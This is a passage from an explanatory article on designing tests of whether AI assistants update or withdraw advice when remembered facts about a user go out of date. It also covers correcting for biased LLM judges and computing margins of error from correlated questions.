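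OpenAI is better placed than most to run such a study, but it has published only the result of an internal test, which uses prompts where the passage of time changes the right answer. In OpenAI's example, a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, and then Sunday arrives. The score on this test rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, while the score for following users' preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, according to The Decoder.

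OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts, the grading method, or how often ChatGPT treats a fact as expired when it is still true. The examples involve trips and dates, where the calendar shows that something has ended. They don't show how ChatGPT would handle Dana's four-day week, or whether it would tell her that the March plan had stopped working.

### A test plan for advice

A better test would give each invented person several versions of the same life and compare the assistant's behaviour across them. For Dana, the versions could differ like this:

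| Version | What happens before 1 July | Good response when she asks how much to save |
|---|---|---|
| Stated change | She says that she now takes home 2,400 | Withdraws the plan to save 600 |
| Implied change | She says her Fridays are free now that she works four days | Asks about her pay, or gives advice that is safe either way |
| Silent change | She says nothing, and the date of the flat viewing passes | Checks whether she has moved before relying on the old rent |
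| No change | She says she now fits the same hours into four days for the same pay | Keeps the plan and doesn't ask about her pay |

The version with no change should closely resemble the version that implies one. If the control were a remark about the weather, an assistant could pass by asking about pay whenever the user mentions work. Suitable controls could include a month of unpaid leave, after which the user's normal pay resumes, and a bonus that doesn't affect salary.

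In the silent version, her pay may have fallen on the timeline without any message that reveals it, so the assistant can't be expected to know the new figure. The grader should judge the answer by what the assistant had been told and how much time had passed.

In every version, the tester should ask how much Dana can save both before 20 April and on 1 July. The July conversation then gets four separate scores:

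| Score | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Detection | Does the assistant treat the 3,000 figure as doubtful or replaced? |
| Tracing | Does it put the savings plan in doubt, but leave the flat checklist alone? |
| Answer | Does its new advice fit what it knows about her now? |
| Withdrawal | Does it tell her that the plan to save 600 has failed or may have failed, and to check any transfer? |

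In the unchanged version, the assistant should carry on as before, and the tester counts every needless update, question and warning. Tests of elapsed time and false premises can supply more cases for the silent version and for questions such as "As I'm saving 600 a month, which account should I use?"

Developers need a separate score for each step to know which one to improve. If an assistant completes each of the four steps 80% of the time, given that it completed the one before, it withdraws the plan in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases, and its developer can't tell from that figure alone where it failed.

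One question must not hint at the answer to a later one. If the tester asks, "What does Dana take home now?" and then asks about her savings, the first question may remind the assistant to check her pay. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) avoids this by making two copies of each conversation, one to test whether the model remembers an instruction and the other to test whether the model follows it. For Dana, a tester would ask about pay in one copy and savings in the other.

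ChatGPT and Claude update their memories during or between real conversations, and outside testers can't move the products' clocks forward. Testers therefore can't fit four months of conversation into an afternoon and would have to run test accounts for weeks in real time. The developers could test much faster by changing the date internally.

### Checking the LLM judge

Wu and colleagues report that LongMemEval's judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. On Memora, where the judge was a majority vote of three models, agreement was 88.3%. Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with long histories than with only the relevant conversation, which they attribute partly to an unstable judge.

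High agreement can hide a large error if most of the mistakes go in one direction. Suppose an assistant answers half the questions correctly. The judge passes 98% of the correct answers, but it also passes 20% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they sound helpful. It agrees with people 89% of the time, yet the assistant's measured score is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 20% = 59%

That is nine points too high, and adding more questions won't bring it down. The remedy is to have people grade a random sample from every version and every assistant without seeing the judge's verdict. If the sample shows that the judge passes a share *s* of correct answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, a measured score *m* can be corrected to

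(*m* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

which here gives (59 − 20) / (98 − 20) = 50%.

LLM judges are less reliable when they have to explain a failure. Fan and colleagues asked two people whether each of 12 wrong answers had come from outdated facts. One agreed with the LLM judge in 58% of cases and the other in 42%. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement should usually be higher, but both people blamed outdated facts less often than the judge did. It is safer to ask the judge simple questions, such as whether the reply tells Dana to pause her transfer, and to design each case so that the cause of a failure is clear from the result.

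### How many people a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, a score from a limited number of questions is uncertain. For *n* independent questions and an accuracy of *p*, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 points either way, so the assistant's real accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 43% to 57%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If OpenAI's test had 200 independent prompts, the margin on its 75.1% would be 6 points, and the improvement from 52.2% would be far too large to be chance, but with 20 prompts the improvement might be chance.

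Several questions about one person are not independent. If an assistant misses Dana's remark about Fridays, it will probably get her savings, her budget and her choice of account wrong too. Let *k* be the number of questions per person and *ρ* the correlation between results for the same person, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The questions are then worth only

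*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *AMemGym*'s 200 questions come from 20 people, with ten questions each. If *ρ* were 0.2, they would be worth about 71 independent questions, and the margin at 50% accuracy would be 12 points. If *ρ* were 1, they would be worth 20, and the margin would be 22 points. Asking the same questions after every round gives more answers but no more people. Memora has the same weakness, since all 600 of its questions are about ten people.

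A tester can estimate the margin without knowing *ρ* by resampling people, keeping each person's data together. The tester draws people at random from the original test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in that test, then recalculates the score. After about a thousand rounds, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on who was in the test.

The questions that only one of two assistants answers correctly are the useful ones for comparing them. Fan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 LongMemEval questions, and its score fell from 84% without a reasoning step to 76% with one. Three answers went from wrong to right, and seven went from right to wrong. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the test can't show whether reasoning helped or hurt.

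For the plan above, 200 invented people with four versions each would make 800 test conversations. The score for each version would be based on 200 different people, with a margin of error of at most 7 points. The tester could also compare how the assistant treats the same person with and without a change.

A test with 200 people would be enough to find common failures in budgeting advice, but not rare and dangerous ones. Even if an assistant gave none of them dangerous advice, its real failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. That would be far too high for a mistake like recommending ibuprofen to someone who takes a blood thinner, so a test of medical advice would need thousands of people.
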